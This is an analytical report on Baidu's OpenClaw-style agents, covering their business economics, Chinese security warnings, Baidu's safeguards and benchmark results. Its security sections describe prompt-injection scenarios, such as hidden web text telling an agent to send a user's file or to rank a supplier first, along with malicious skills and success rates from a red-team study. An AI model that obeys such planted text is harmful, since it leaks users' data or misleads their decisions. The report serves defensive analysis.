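The claim to be first covers only China and a set of marketing skills for companies. The index already included skills for marketing strategy, cold emails and TikTok promotion. Keyue may still have had an advantage with large companies, which often prefer a supplier they can call when something breaks.

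### Agents and search advertising

Baidu's search business was built on advertising, so agents that read search results for their owners add demand for its search service but also threaten its advertising revenue. That revenue was already falling in 2025, when Baidu was putting more AI answers into its search pages and telling investors that these answers did not yet earn much.

Whether paid searches could make up the difference depends on how many an agent makes. If a person comparing washing machines would search Baidu twice and an agent would search six times, Baidu would earn the same total by making a third as much from each agent search as from each human one. Agents can search very thoroughly, so this is conceivable.

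But a search for washing machines or a dentist attracts far more advertisers than a search for the height of a mountain. If people hand their shopping to agents before other kinds of searches, Baidu loses its most valuable searches and gets a small flat fee in return. It would also struggle to raise that fee, because some competing skills, such as the DuckDuckGo skill in the index, are free and need no key.

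Baidu could sell places in the results it sends to agents. But a paid result would be worthless to the advertiser if the model ignored it. If the model used it, someone might get a recommendation for a washing machine without learning that it was paid for, and users who found out would have good reason to switch to another search skill. A commission on completed purchases would avoid some of these problems, but Tencent is better placed to collect one. 钛媒体 points out that Tencent could turn the services in WeChat's millions of mini-programs into skills and take a share of each transaction.

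Still, refusing to serve agents would not bring the advertising back, because a lobster without Baidu's skill would use another search engine and Baidu would lose both the click and the fee. Some agent searches are also new business from people who would otherwise have used a competitor or not searched at all. The skill therefore limits Baidu's loss and makes sense even if it earns much less than advertising did, but there is no sign so far that it has replaced the lost income.

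Robin Li named search agents as Baidu's main focus in his first internal speech of 2026, Cheng Zi reports in *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. Around the same time, a team showed Li how many calls and tokens a carmaker's agents had used, and he asked how many of the agents were active, according to Leiphone. In May he made daily active agents his preferred measure of the industry's success. More active agents should mean more searches, but the measure doesn't show whether anyone pays for them.

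By August Baidu was also putting its experience in search and marketing into DuMate's skills and suites. 紫牛新闻 (2026) reported Shen as saying that competition between agents would ultimately depend on the AI cloud behind them. When DuMate runs a search, Baidu can also earn money from the model and the server, which it often can't do when the search comes from somebody else's agent.

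## Security warnings and Baidu's safeguards

Baidu designed its lobster agents for people who could not install OpenClaw themselves. In January, one of OpenClaw's maintainers had warned that the program was too dangerous for anyone who could not use a command line. Baidu's agents did not require a command line, but they could still read files, use accounts and place orders. In March, Chinese authorities issued a series of warnings about OpenClaw, and Baidu advertised DuMate partly on its security features.

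### How an agent can do damage

OpenClaw can delete data by mistake even when no attacker is involved. The Meta employee who lost emails to OpenClaw had first tested it on a simulated mailbox for weeks, according to Fudan University's *Interprets the Vision and Governance of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). Her real inbox held so much mail that OpenClaw probably shortened the conversation to make room, which removed her instruction to ask first.

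Agents can also leak data by accident. If an employee lets an agent read their work email and then adds the agent to a team chat, it might answer a colleague's question about next year's budget with figures from a confidential message. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists leaks between users among the program's privacy risks and notes that stored conversations can keep sensitive details long after a task ends.

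In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an AI agent will read. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to summarise a hotel's web page, and hidden text on the page might instruct the agent to send one of the traveller's files to a stranger. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CNCERT, China's national internet emergency centre, warned about such pages in March. If the agent saves the planted instruction in its memory, it may also act on it weeks later.

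Agents can also pick up instructions from text written by other agents. On 13 March, a forum for AI agents opened on Tieba, Baidu's discussion site. Only agents may post there. It had 40,000 followers by the end of the month, according to DoNews. An agent that reads the forum takes in text from strangers' agents, and any post could contain instructions.

A malicious skill appears useful. For example, one that converts PDFs could also copy saved passwords. A Chinese university's security notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, warns that some skills can give hackers long-term control of a computer. It gives a similar warning about the strangers people paid to install OpenClaw, who could add a hidden program before the owner first used the agent.

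Anyone on the internet can reach an exposed server. If someone rents a server for a lobster and leaves its control page open, a stranger who finds the address could read the chats and use the email account. According to the university notice, older versions of the Gateway accepted connections from any address by default. The notice also cites a count of more than 340,000 exposed copies worldwide. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) describes an official alert warning that remote visitors did not need to log in and that OpenClaw might store access keys and chats as readable text.

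An agent that can steal data can usually access private information, read material from strangers and send messages out. One researcher called this combination a "lethal trifecta", according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). An agent that can read an electricity bill in someone's mailbox and send email has all three abilities. Removing one makes theft much harder but also makes the agent less useful.

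### China's response in March 2026

CNCERT issued its first alert on 10 March, warning that OpenClaw's weak default settings could let an attacker take full control of the system (Liao and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

By the next day, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices about OpenClaw. The notices varied in strictness, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star based on unnamed sources. Some banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing copies so that their superiors could check and possibly remove them. One source said a ban also covered the families of military personnel. The notices were private, so it is unclear how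 many organisations faced a complete ban.

Also on 11 March, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts" for everyone who used OpenClaw. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises the main points, which include installing official updates, limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it as few permissions as possible. The full Chinese text is more specific:

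- A person should confirm important actions such as deleting files, sending data and changing system settings.
- The agent should preferably run in an isolated space, without administrator rights.
- Users should avoid any skill that asks them to download a ZIP file, run a script or enter a password.
- Agents that trade in financial markets need an emergency stop, because a faulty one could place orders again and again.

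On 15 March the National Internet Finance Association issued an alert about OpenClaw, which Zhou's *Industry body warns of OpenClaw risks in financial sector* (2026) describes as the first specifically for finance. The alert was for consumers as well as institutions and also covered fraud, according to Caixin's *China Internet Finance Body Raises Alarm Over OpenClaw AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* mentions a separate central bank warning about AI in finance. An official notice on the news site Huanqiu cites more than 80 known security flaws in OpenClaw and says that industrial companies should, in principle, not give it system-level permissions.

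On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published a practice guide with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. It advises individuals to run OpenClaw on a spare device, or in a virtual machine or container that isolates it from the rest of the computer. It also advises against installing it on an everyday work computer or letting it store or process sensitive personal data. That last recommendation is hard to follow because it rules out much of what people want a personal agent for, such as dealing with email.

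### Whether the rules covered Baidu's products

The practice guide clearly applied to DuClaw, because Baidu is the cloud provider that runs it. According to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*, the guide recommends that such companies assess and strengthen the security of their servers, add suitable protection, and secure customers' data and the software they obtain from others. Neither Newsgd nor Cui mentions a penalty for ignoring these recommendations.

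It is less clear whether the notices to state bodies covered Baidu's products. Bloomberg's sources spoke of installing OpenClaw and "related apps", which could include DuMate. DuClaw runs in a web page, so a bank clerk could use it without installing anything. But a clerk who pasted in customers' records would be sending them outside the bank, and data leaks were one of the risks that prompted the notices. A cautious bank would probably have treated both products like OpenClaw.

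The ministry's advice is also ambiguous. It tells companies not to allow unapproved "lobster" agents on their internal networks. Baidu marketed DuMate as a lobster, so an employee would probably have needed permission to use it there. The advice also warns against third-party *jìngxiàng*, a word that can mean either a copy of a download site or a ready-made disk image. If it means disk images, the advice would discourage people from renting servers with OpenClaw preinstalled, which several Chinese cloud companies were offering. The ministry's platform drew up the advice with help from companies that supply agents, so it probably did not mean to rule out their products.

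ByteDance sold ArkClaw to customers but reportedly banned its own employees from installing OpenClaw in core production systems and recommended an internal tool called ByteClaw.

Banks also stayed interested in lobsters, and by mid-April two large state-owned banks had announced their own versions, according to *Lenders unveil own OpenClaw AI versions* (Jiang, 2026). One of them, Postal Savings Bank of China, worked with openJiuwen, an open-source agent platform. Analysts told Jiang that banks could not use open-source agents as they were and would have to run them on private systems with extra protection. This need for protection gave Baidu a reason to sell companies an agent with more controls, but the two banks' announcements showed that a large bank could get one elsewhere.

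### DuMate's safeguards

DuMate came out on the same day as the practice guide, and Baidu advertised its security sandbox, operation approvals and permission controls. DuMate needs the user's approval before it deletes files, changes the system or sends data out. Users can choose which folders it can open, and an audit log records what it does.

The ministry's platform had also recommended requiring approval for deletion, system changes and outgoing data 11 days earlier. Baidu may have followed that advice, or it may have chosen the same three independently because they are obvious actions to restrict first.

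| Danger | Baidu's main protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | DuMate asks before deleting files | The agent may overwrite a good file with a bad one |
| Data leak | DuMate asks before sending data out | The user may approve a file without checking its contents |
| Prompt injection | The sandbox and approvals limit the agent's actions | The model may still follow the planted text |
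| Malicious skill | The sandbox limits the skill, and companies can choose which skills staff use | The skill may misuse files that the agent is allowed to open |
| Exposed server | Baidu runs the server for DuClaw | A mistake by Baidu could expose many customers |

A sandbox protects only what is outside it, so DuMate could still damage files it needs for a task, such as a folder of invoices it is asked to sort. It could work on copies and let the user compare the results with the originals before replacing them, but it is unclear whether DuMate does this. OpenClaw also has a sandbox, but it is off by default, even in version 2.0. DuMate would be safer for beginners if its sandbox is on by default.

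Whether the sandbox satisfies the practice guide is debatable. DuMate is an office program, so people naturally install it on their everyday work computer, which the guide says to avoid. The sandbox could provide much the same separation as a container if it is strong, but otherwise the user would still face the risk that the guide was meant to prevent.

Folder permissions are probably the most dependable of these safeguards, because they do not rely on the model's judgement or the user's attention. If the software blocks DuMate from a folder of tax records, a malicious web page cannot make the agent open it. However, many people will find it easier to share their whole Documents folder than to choose the right subfolders for each job.

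Folder permissions don't protect online accounts, which an agent can use whenever its browser is logged in. Jin and colleagues list the misuse of logged-in browsers among the main attacks on OpenClaw. A separate browser with no saved logins would reduce the danger, but the user would have to log in again for many tasks.

The approval for outgoing data probably covers emails, uploads and similar actions, but not the text that DuMate sends to Baidu's own servers. DuMate sends complex reasoning to the cloud, and asking about every such message would make it unusable. gywb.cn's *花500元安装的“龙虾”，有人已经花199元卸载了* (2026) recommended hosted lobsters for tasks that were not private, and the same caution applies to the part of DuMate that runs in the cloud.

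Audit logs mainly help after something has gone wrong. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the company can use the log to find out which file the agent sent and when, and so whom to warn, but it cannot get the list back. The log may also contain confidential file names and messages, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the files.

### What approval prompts cannot prevent

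Even when software enforces an approval step, as DuMate's does, the step is only useful if the user understands what the agent is about to do. A manager who has just asked for a sales report will probably agree to send "report.xlsx" to a client. If the agent has added a sheet with other customers' phone numbers, the manager can't tell from the file name.

As with RedClaw, people may stop reading prompts that appear too often. If DuMate has to delete 300 old files, one prompt for the whole batch is more practical than 300 prompts, but the user can easily overlook an important file in the list. Overnight jobs are harder to handle because the agent must either wait until morning or get the owner's approval in advance, before anyone knows what it will find.

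Steps that look harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. Ying and colleagues describe attacks in which an agent uses ordinary tools to read a private file, compress it and send it away. DuMate would probably ask the user only about the last step, when the file might already have an innocent name. Ying and colleagues propose software that compares the whole plan with the user's request, and so could detect, for example, a calendar agent opening system files. In March this was mostly a design, and it would be difficult to build because legitimate office tasks also read, compress and send files.

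An agent can cause harm without taking any of the three actions that need approval. Suppose a manager asks DuMate to compare five suppliers, and one supplier's website contains hidden instructions for agents to rank it first. DuMate could follow them without deleting a file, changing a setting or sending anything out. The manager would see the wrong supplier at the top of a neat table and might sign a contract because of it. Checking the important facts against their sources is the best protection, but it uses up some of the time the agent saved.

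### The "security lobster"

Coverage of the March event described Baidu's "security lobster" (安全虾) as meant to protect people and companies that ran lobsters, but did not explain how it worked, what it cost or which agents it supported. It may have been a new program or a new name for security services that Baidu already sold.

On 13 March, Tencent added a "lobster manager" to its security program for personal computers. According to DoNews, it runs agents in a sandbox, looks for known flaws, blocks threats as they occur and records what the agents do. There is no good evidence that Baidu offered something similar, though it may have.

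The security company 360 had a product called 安全龙虾, almost the same Chinese name as Baidu's product. On the day of Baidu's event, 360 admitted that it had accidentally released the product's private key, a secret file that proves a server's identity. Someone with the key might have been able to impersonate the server and intercept users' data. 360 blamed a mistake in the release process and cancelled the key's certificate. The incident did not involve Baidu, but it shows that a security product can introduce weaknesses.

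### A test of OpenClaw and five Chinese versions

In April, researchers at Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom published *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six lobsters: OpenClaw, Zhipu's AutoClaw, Tencent's QClaw, Moonshot's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and ByteDance's ArkClaw. The 205 test cases covered 13 categories, ranging from gathering information about a computer to stealing data and disrupting a business.

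All six agents showed substantial risk and were much easier to misuse than the same language models on their own. The most common weakness was to information-gathering attacks, such as finding out which accounts and machines were on a network. These attacks succeeded more than 65 percent of the time on average, and they are hard to block because a technician looking for a fault might make the same requests.

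The results depended on both the model and the harness:

| Harness | Model | Type of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4-Mini | Sending data out | 0% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | Sending data out | 20% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | Moving to other computers on the network | 8% |
| KimiClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | Moving to other computers on the network | 67% |
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | Obtaining passwords and keys | 86% |
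| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | Gaining higher permissions | 70% |

Replacing GPT-5.4-Mini with Kimi-K2.5 in the OpenClaw harness raised the success rate for sending data out from zero to 20 percent. Replacing OpenClaw with KimiClaw, while keeping Kimi-K2.5 as the model, raised the rate for moving to other computers from 8 to 67 percent. Wang and colleagues think this is likely because KimiClaw coordinates tools more closely, continues through more steps and has looser restrictions.

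The individual percentages are imprecise because the 205 cases are spread across 13 categories, an average of about 16 each. The 8 and 67 percent figures would fit one and eight successes in 12 attempts. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but a difference of ten points between two products would mean little. Companies have also updated their agents and models since April, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

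KimiClaw also shows why a list of safeguards is weak evidence of safety. Its website blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the location of important system files. This stops the most obvious requests, but KimiClaw still had one of the highest rates in the study for moving to other computers.

Baidu's products were not among the six, so it is unclear how they would have performed. DuMate's required approvals might have stopped some attempts to send data out or change permissions. They would have done less against information gathering, because looking around a computer does not delete anything, change the system or send data out. Folder permissions would help protect files, but not necessarily lists of accounts or other machines.

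The study also suggests that DuClaw's safety could vary with the model its user picks. Kimi-K2.5 was one of the choices at launch, and switching to it from another model might change how the agent reacted to a malicious web page. Baidu updated DuMate so often that it would have to repeat any security test frequently.

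## Tests of how well the agents work

Baidu's agents have been tested on ordinary work. Between May and August 2026, Baidu came first in four benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. DuMate won three of the four. The April security study did not include Baidu's agents.

| Benchmark | Who runs it | Tasks | Scoring | Baidu's best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | Kilo Code, which sells hosted OpenClaw | 147 | Automatic checks and a language model as judge | DuMate, 93.3% |
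| DeepResearch Bench | Academic researchers | 100 | A model compares each report with a reference report | DuMate, 58.03 |
| XClaw | SuperCLUE, a Chinese testing organisation | Five kinds of office work | Average of three runs | Wenxin Assistant, 97.62 |
| DuMateBench | Baidu and university researchers | 200 | Checklists (30%) and a model as judge (70%) | DuMate, 85.48 |

None of these first places went to RedClaw or the Xiaodu lobster, for which there is much less evidence.

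### PinchBench

Kilo Code created PinchBench to help its customers choose a model for OpenClaw. Kilo Code's *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* lists the 23 tasks in an early version, including declining a meeting politely, sorting emails by urgency and turning a written request into a calendar entry. Small programs check facts such as whether the right file exists, and a language model grades qualities such as clear writing. Some tasks use both.

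On 8 May, 环球网 reported that DuMate held three of the top five places, including first and second with 93.3 and 93.2 percent. It gave 91.6 percent for OpenAI and 89.0 percent for Anthropic for comparison, and concluded that the same model works better inside DuMate. However, it did not say which model each DuMate entry used, so it is unclear which scores to compare.

DuMate led OpenAI's entry on PinchBench by 1.7 points. If each of the 147 tasks were graded pass or fail, that lead would equal about 2.5 tasks, and its lead over Anthropic's entry would equal about six. PinchBench also gives partial credit, so the lead could instead come from slightly higher marks on many tasks. As a measure of office work in general, a score near 93 percent on this many tasks has a margin of error of about four points either way. DuMate was clearly among the best entries, but the test is too small to show that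 it was better than OpenAI's.

The early scoring also had faults, according to Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here*. An agent that ran one easy task and scored 100 percent could rank above an agent that ran all 23 and scored 94.8 percent. Grading sometimes started before the record of a run was complete, which gave wrong scores without any warning. Version 2.0 has 148 tasks and accounts for how many each agent ran. 环球网 counted 147 tasks, so DuMate's scores probably come from this version or one close to it.

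By early June, a fast version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in ordinary OpenClaw, had the highest average in Kilo's own runs, at 93.5 percent, slightly above DuMate's May score. DuMate is not among the 20 entries in Kilo's *Best Models for OpenClaw*, but that list ranks models in official runs, and DuMate is a harness. DuMate's results were probably a community submission, which PinchBench marks as unofficial.

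The June list probably mixes the short and long versions of the test, because most of the newer models took between two and a half and five hours, while the older ones took less than half an hour. Kimi K2.6 has a best score of 100 percent and an average time of 79 seconds, which suggests it ran only a few tasks.

### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench* tests only one of DuMate's functions, searching for information and writing a long report. More than 100 specialists helped write its tasks, which cover 22 fields at doctoral level. Half of the tasks are in Chinese and half are in English.

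DuMate's 58.03 is on a different scale from the 93.3, so the two can't be compared directly. For DuMate's score, a language model grades the agent's report and a reference report on the same criteria. The score is the agent's share of the combined points, so 50 means a tie. DuMate's score means its reports earned roughly 38 percent more points than the reference reports.

Baidu's DuMate team published the full ranking in June in *DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026). DuMate's score was an average of three runs. ZTE, a telecoms equipment maker, was second with 57.27, and the next three systems scored between 57.00 and 57.08. OpenAI's research agent scored 46.45, but that figure came from the benchmark's original paper and is weak evidence about OpenAI's later products.

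DuMate's research function divides a question into parts and gives each one to a separate search agent. Each agent can run up to ten rounds of three searches, with three results per search, for a maximum of 90 results. The system also writes a checklist for each question and uses it to look for gaps in the evidence, stopping when it finds no more gaps or reaches its limit.

In Baidu's tests, removing the checklists lowered DuMate's score by only half a point, to 57.53. When DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the final reports, the score fell to 57.21, just below ZTE's, so DuMate's first place depended partly on which model wrote the reports.

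A second version of the benchmark better shows what the reports leave out. It has 132 tasks and 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, which the organisers took from experts' reports. DuMate came first again, with 61.95 percent to iFlow-Researcher's 59.91 percent. DuMate's reports met 90 percent of the criteria for presentation but only 58 percent of those for finding information, so a report that looks finished can still lack about two-fifths of the facts an expert would include.

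*DeepResearch Bench* also has a method for checking whether citations support the text. Baidu's comparison uses only the quality score, so it does not show how reliable DuMate's citations were.

### XClaw and the ceiling effect

In August, SuperCLUE published the second round of XClaw, which compared ten Chinese office agents on data processing, writing, memory, coding and research. SuperCLUE ran every task three times and averaged the scores. According to 快科技's *国产龙虾Claw大对决* (2026), Baidu's Wenxin Assistant came first with 97.62 points. Wenxin is the Chinese name for Ernie, and the assistant is a separate product from DuMate.

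It is unclear whether DuMate took part, because 快科技 names only three other products (Xiaomi's MiMo Claw, Tencent's WorkBuddy and MiniMax's MaxClaw). DuMate could be one of the six it doesn't name. The result is good for Baidu but doesn't show how well DuMate works.

The ten products averaged 94.53, and only 6.31 points separated the first from the last. This is a ceiling effect, meaning the test was so easy that nearly every product got close to full marks and its scores don't separate the good from the excellent. Almost all the products had near-perfect scores for writing and memory. MiMo Claw finished second, 0.13 points ahead of WorkBuddy, but another three runs could easily reverse their order.

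Coding was harder, with an average of 87 points, and the best product, MiMo Claw, scored 17.59 points more than the worst. If the five areas counted equally, this gap would add 3.5 points to the difference in total scores, more than half the gap between first and last place overall. The coding scores are therefore more useful than the overall ranking to someone who needs an agent for coding.

Wenxin Assistant lost 2.38 points and the last-place product lost 8.69, nearly four times as many. Although both scores are high, an office that gives an agent hundreds of jobs a month might notice the difference.

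### How DuMateBench works

Baidu launched DuMateBench in late August as a public leaderboard for agents that have to deliver finished work, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches DuMateBench benchmark for real world AI agent delivery* (2026). Niu and colleagues built its 200 tasks from real DuMate sessions and tested DuMate and four other harnesses on them.

Suppose a user uploaded three spreadsheets, asked DuMate for a chart and then a report, and corrected the report request twice. To turn the report into a test, the researchers would restore the files to their state just before that request. With help from Claude Opus 4.8, they would combine the request and its corrections into one complete instruction. They would remove everything DuMate produced afterwards, because it could give away the answer. Human reviewers would then check that the task was solvable and faithful to the original.

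A single clear instruction is easier to follow than a series of corrections, but the researchers made the working conditions harder in three ways:

- **Missing tools:** The test computer lacks some of the programs a task may need, so the agent has to install them or find another method. It also has limited memory and storage.
- **Unstable connections:** Website addresses stop working, connections slow down and some sites become unreachable for several seconds at a time. Text recognition also fails the first time an agent uses it.
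- **Noisy folders:** The agent has to find the right files among old drafts, unrelated notes and similar names.

Every 45 seconds, the test may start one or more of three network faults, which have chances of 35, 45 and 25 percent. At least one starts about 73 percent of the time. The faults affect the agent's work but not its connection to its language model.

Each task has about six automatic checks, for a total of 1,257. Most test whether a file exists, opens properly and contains what the user asked for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then rates the quality of the work, such as whether a spreadsheet's analysis is useful. The automatic checks make up 30 percent of the final score and Gemini's ratings make up the other 70 percent.

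The paper is inconsistent about what the tasks cover. There are 8 broad scenarios and 17 capabilities in the abstract, but 5 scenarios and 14 capabilities in the detailed description, and TechNode reported 6 categories. The larger numbers may come from an earlier draft. The scores don't depend on these categories, but the mismatch makes the paper's claims about the benchmark's range less reliable.

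### DuMate's lead over other harnesses

Niu and colleagues combined the five harnesses with four models. Besides DuMate and OpenClaw, they tested Anthropic's Claude Code and two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenCode. These are the final scores out of 100:

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 81.5 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Hermes | 80.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 82.2 |
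| Claude Code | 78.3 | 81.4 | 66.7 | 80.5 |
| OpenCode | 69.1 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| OpenClaw | 78.0 | 58.2 | 72.5 | 78.9 |

DuMate came first with every model, but its lead over the next harness was only 1.0 to 3.7 points. Its scores also varied the least between models, which is useful for a company that may later switch to a cheaper one.

OpenClaw's score of 58.2 with Opus is suspiciously low. The same model averaged 90.5 percent in OpenClaw in Kilo's official PinchBench runs. DuMateBench is harder, but Opus scored about 80 or more on it in every other harness. This version of OpenClaw may not have worked properly with Opus, so DuMate's 27-point lead over OpenClaw here is probably larger than usual.

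DuMate also had an advantage. The tasks came from its own users, who may have chosen it because it suited their work. The records Baidu uses to improve DuMate could include the sessions that became test tasks. Three of the paper's authors, Lingyong Yan, Can Xu and Yukun Zhao, also worked on DuMate's research system.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave every harness the same instructions and files, let each one work in its normal way, and published the code and data so that others could repeat the test. Still, a lead of one or two points on Baidu's own benchmark is weak evidence that DuMate is better in general. A test on tasks from another company's users would be more convincing, and the benchmark Tencent has published, named after WorkBuddy, could provide one.

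DuMate's most impressive result was in a separate test, where the researchers added outdated copies, duplicates and files with conflicting numbers to confuse the agents. They ran all five harnesses with Opus. At the test's highest level, DuMate lost 1.7 points, compared with 9.5 for OpenClaw, 10.5 for OpenCode, 18.5 for Claude Code and 20.1 for Hermes. A home advantage could explain part of such a large difference, but probably not all of it. Many work folders contain several versions of the same file, so this strength could matter in daily use.

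There was no similar comparison for missing tools or network faults. All the main runs included both, so it is unclear how much these problems lowered each agent's score.

### What the extra points cost

DuMate was slow. With Opus, it took 17 minutes per task, more than twice as long as Claude Code.

| Harness with Opus 4.8 | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 17.3 | 1.56 million |
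| Hermes | 81.8 | 8.6 | 0.77 million |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 7.7 | 0.35 million |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 10.1 | 0.78 million |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 5.0 | 0.82 million |

DuMate scored four points higher than Claude Code but used more than four times as many tokens. At the Kimi K2.7-Code rates used earlier to price a DuClaw task, DuMate's tokens would cost 2.4 to 10.4 yuan per task and Claude Code's 0.8 to 2.6 yuan, depending on how much of the text qualified for the caching discount. The extra cost may be worthwhile for a bid document, but probably not for routine filing.

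How DuMate compares with Claude Code depends on the model. With GLM-5.2, DuMate scored almost 14 points more and used 2.3 million tokens per task, while Claude Code used 4.6 million. DuMate also used fewer tokens with DeepSeek. A company that wants to control its costs therefore has to test the harness and model together.

### Why the agents failed

Niu and colleagues examined 50 incomplete runs each from DuMate and Claude Code and chose one main cause for every failure.

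| Main cause | DuMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Ran out of time or stopped early | 14 | 16 |
| Made a mistake in the work or used a tool wrongly | 15 | 11 |
| Misunderstood the request or its background | 7 | 18 |
| Could not overcome a missing tool or failed connection | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

These numbers describe how the agents failed but don't measure how often. DuMate seems better at keeping to the request but worse at recovering when something breaks. In one run, it had to write a report on Huaneng Power, a Chinese electricity company. Its web search and the backup both failed, so it tried other sources, then delivered a report that marked the news and market sentiment sections as "unverifiable". The report was incomplete, but that was much better than inventing the missing information.

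Another failure would be harder for a user to notice. DuMate wrote a report for investors from a set of Word files and had to keep every number consistent with them. The lot size for trading shares was 2,000 in the report but 2,500 in the source. DuMate had added the figure without checking it and did not flag it in the report.

### High scores and unfinished tasks

The DuMateBench abstract reports large gaps in strict task completion, which means passing every automatic check for a task. DuMate with Opus passed 91 percent of the checks on average, but a task with six checks counts as incomplete even if the agent passes five.

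Suppose all 200 tasks had exactly six checks, 1,200 in total. At DuMate's rate, it would miss about 109. The number of completed tasks would depend on where those misses fell:

| How the 109 missed checks fall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All in the same few tasks | About 182 of 200 (91%) |
| At random | About 113 of 200 (56%) |
| Each in a different task | 91 of 200 (45%) |

The true figure could be anywhere in this range. Niu and colleagues define strict completion but do not report a completion rate for any of the 20 combinations. A manager therefore cannot work out from the published scores how many jobs DuMate would finish without help.

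Strict completion is also an imperfect measure. A report with a slightly wrong file name fails, even though the name could be fixed in seconds, while one with the wrong lot size might pass if no check covered that number. For office work, the most useful measure would be the time people spend correcting the result.

PinchBench has the same problem because it gives partial credit, so DuMate's score of 93.3 percent does not mean that it completed 93 percent of the tasks perfectly.

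### Harder tests of OpenClaw

Other benchmarks show that lobster agents have plenty of room to improve. *WildClawBench* tests OpenClaw on 60 difficult tasks, such as arranging a meeting over several rounds of email or clipping the goals from a video of a football match. The best model initially scored 62.2 percent, and later runs raised the top score to 67.2 percent. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* has 100 tasks that would take a person an average of 2.32 hours each, and it also measures whether agents complete them at a reasonable cost.

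*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 676 Mac tasks and counted a task as complete only if the agent met every requirement. OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 completed 73.7 percent of the tasks on the first attempt. The same model completed 39.2 percent when it could use only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from its ready-made skills. On tasks without a suitable skill, most models did worse in OpenClaw than with the simple screen controls. DuMate, which Fu and colleagues did not test, also relies on skills and may have the same weakness. A company whose work falls outside Baidu's suites would be wise to try DuMate on a few of its own jobs before paying for it.

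## Users and revenue after the OpenClaw craze faded

Interest in OpenClaw fell quickly after March 2026. Over the following months DuMate, which Baidu had first marketed as a "lobster" agent, gained millions of users. Baidu's financial results through September show little sign that this growth brought in much revenue.

### The fall in numbers

Most of the figures come from *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* (字母AI, 2026), an article about Steinberger published the day after OpenClaw 2.0 came out. Programmers install OpenClaw through npm, a public store of code packages, so its npm download count is another rough measure of interest.

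| Measure | Spring 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Online visits | 28.8 million at the peak | 14.2 million in April, under 10 million by late August |
| npm downloads | Over 1.5 million a week in mid-March | Back to the level before the craze by the end of August |
| New GitHub stars | About 3,400 a day in late February | About 800 a week in late August |
| Active copies in China | 85,000 in mid-March | Fewer than in the United States by September |

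The February figure for stars comes from the totals that Willison and GitHub recorded on 15 February and 2 March. 字母AI gives an average of 5,900 a day for February and March, which must be too high. OpenClaw had 100,000 stars at the end of January, so that rate would have brought it to about 450,000 by the end of March, but it had only 388,000 at the end of August. Even using the lower February figure, the rate fell by more than 95 percent.

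The npm figures probably overstate the loss of users. OpenClaw's developers had released 106 stable versions in 230 days, about one every two days, and each one gave existing users a reason to download the program again. They then released no stable version for almost seven weeks before version 2.0. Part of the drop in downloads in August therefore came from existing users having no new version to install.

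The comparison between countries is weak evidence of a fall in China, because Capelouto gives no new counts and the countries' order would also have changed if American use had grown faster. But visits, stars and downloads all fell sharply, so the craze was almost certainly over by the summer.

### Why people lost interest

Capelouto blames the decline on the difficulty of using OpenClaw and the cost of tokens. Costs rose for many users on 4 April, when Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw. Subscribers had to buy extra usage at a 30 percent discount or pay by the token. Steinberger later said that tuning the program so closely to Anthropic's models had been a strategic mistake. Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, so the subscription change probably explains less of the decline there.

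Easier installation helped only briefly. 爱范儿 argues that many ordinary users got their lobster running but then could not think of a task that justified leaving the computer on every day. A chatbot is useful as soon as someone has a question, but an agent's owner has to find a suitable task, decide what the agent may access and fix what goes wrong. Hobbyists enjoyed that work, but people who had queued outside Tencent for a free installation may have expected the agent to do it for them.

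OpenClaw was also unreliable. The Gateway could crash without restarting itself, and users had to re-explain the background to a job every few days because the agent lost track of long conversations. Frequent updates sometimes broke a setup that had worked the day before.

It is harder to tell how much the security warnings mattered. Most came in March, just before visits halved, but the timing is equally consistent with the novelty wearing off, and Capelouto does not mention security as a cause. The warnings probably affected banks and government offices, which could forbid the program, more than people at home.

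As interest in OpenClaw faded, users moved to competing agents. By April, at least 14 leading Chinese internet, AI and hardware companies had lobster products, according to a count cited by 爱范儿. 字母AI guesses that the big companies' office agents could do 90 percent of what a general agent did, with simpler prices, easier setup and subsidies. In late August, the open-source agent Hermes was gaining almost 9,000 GitHub stars a week, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. OpenAI reported 5 million weekly users for its own agent, Codex, in June and 20 million active users in August.

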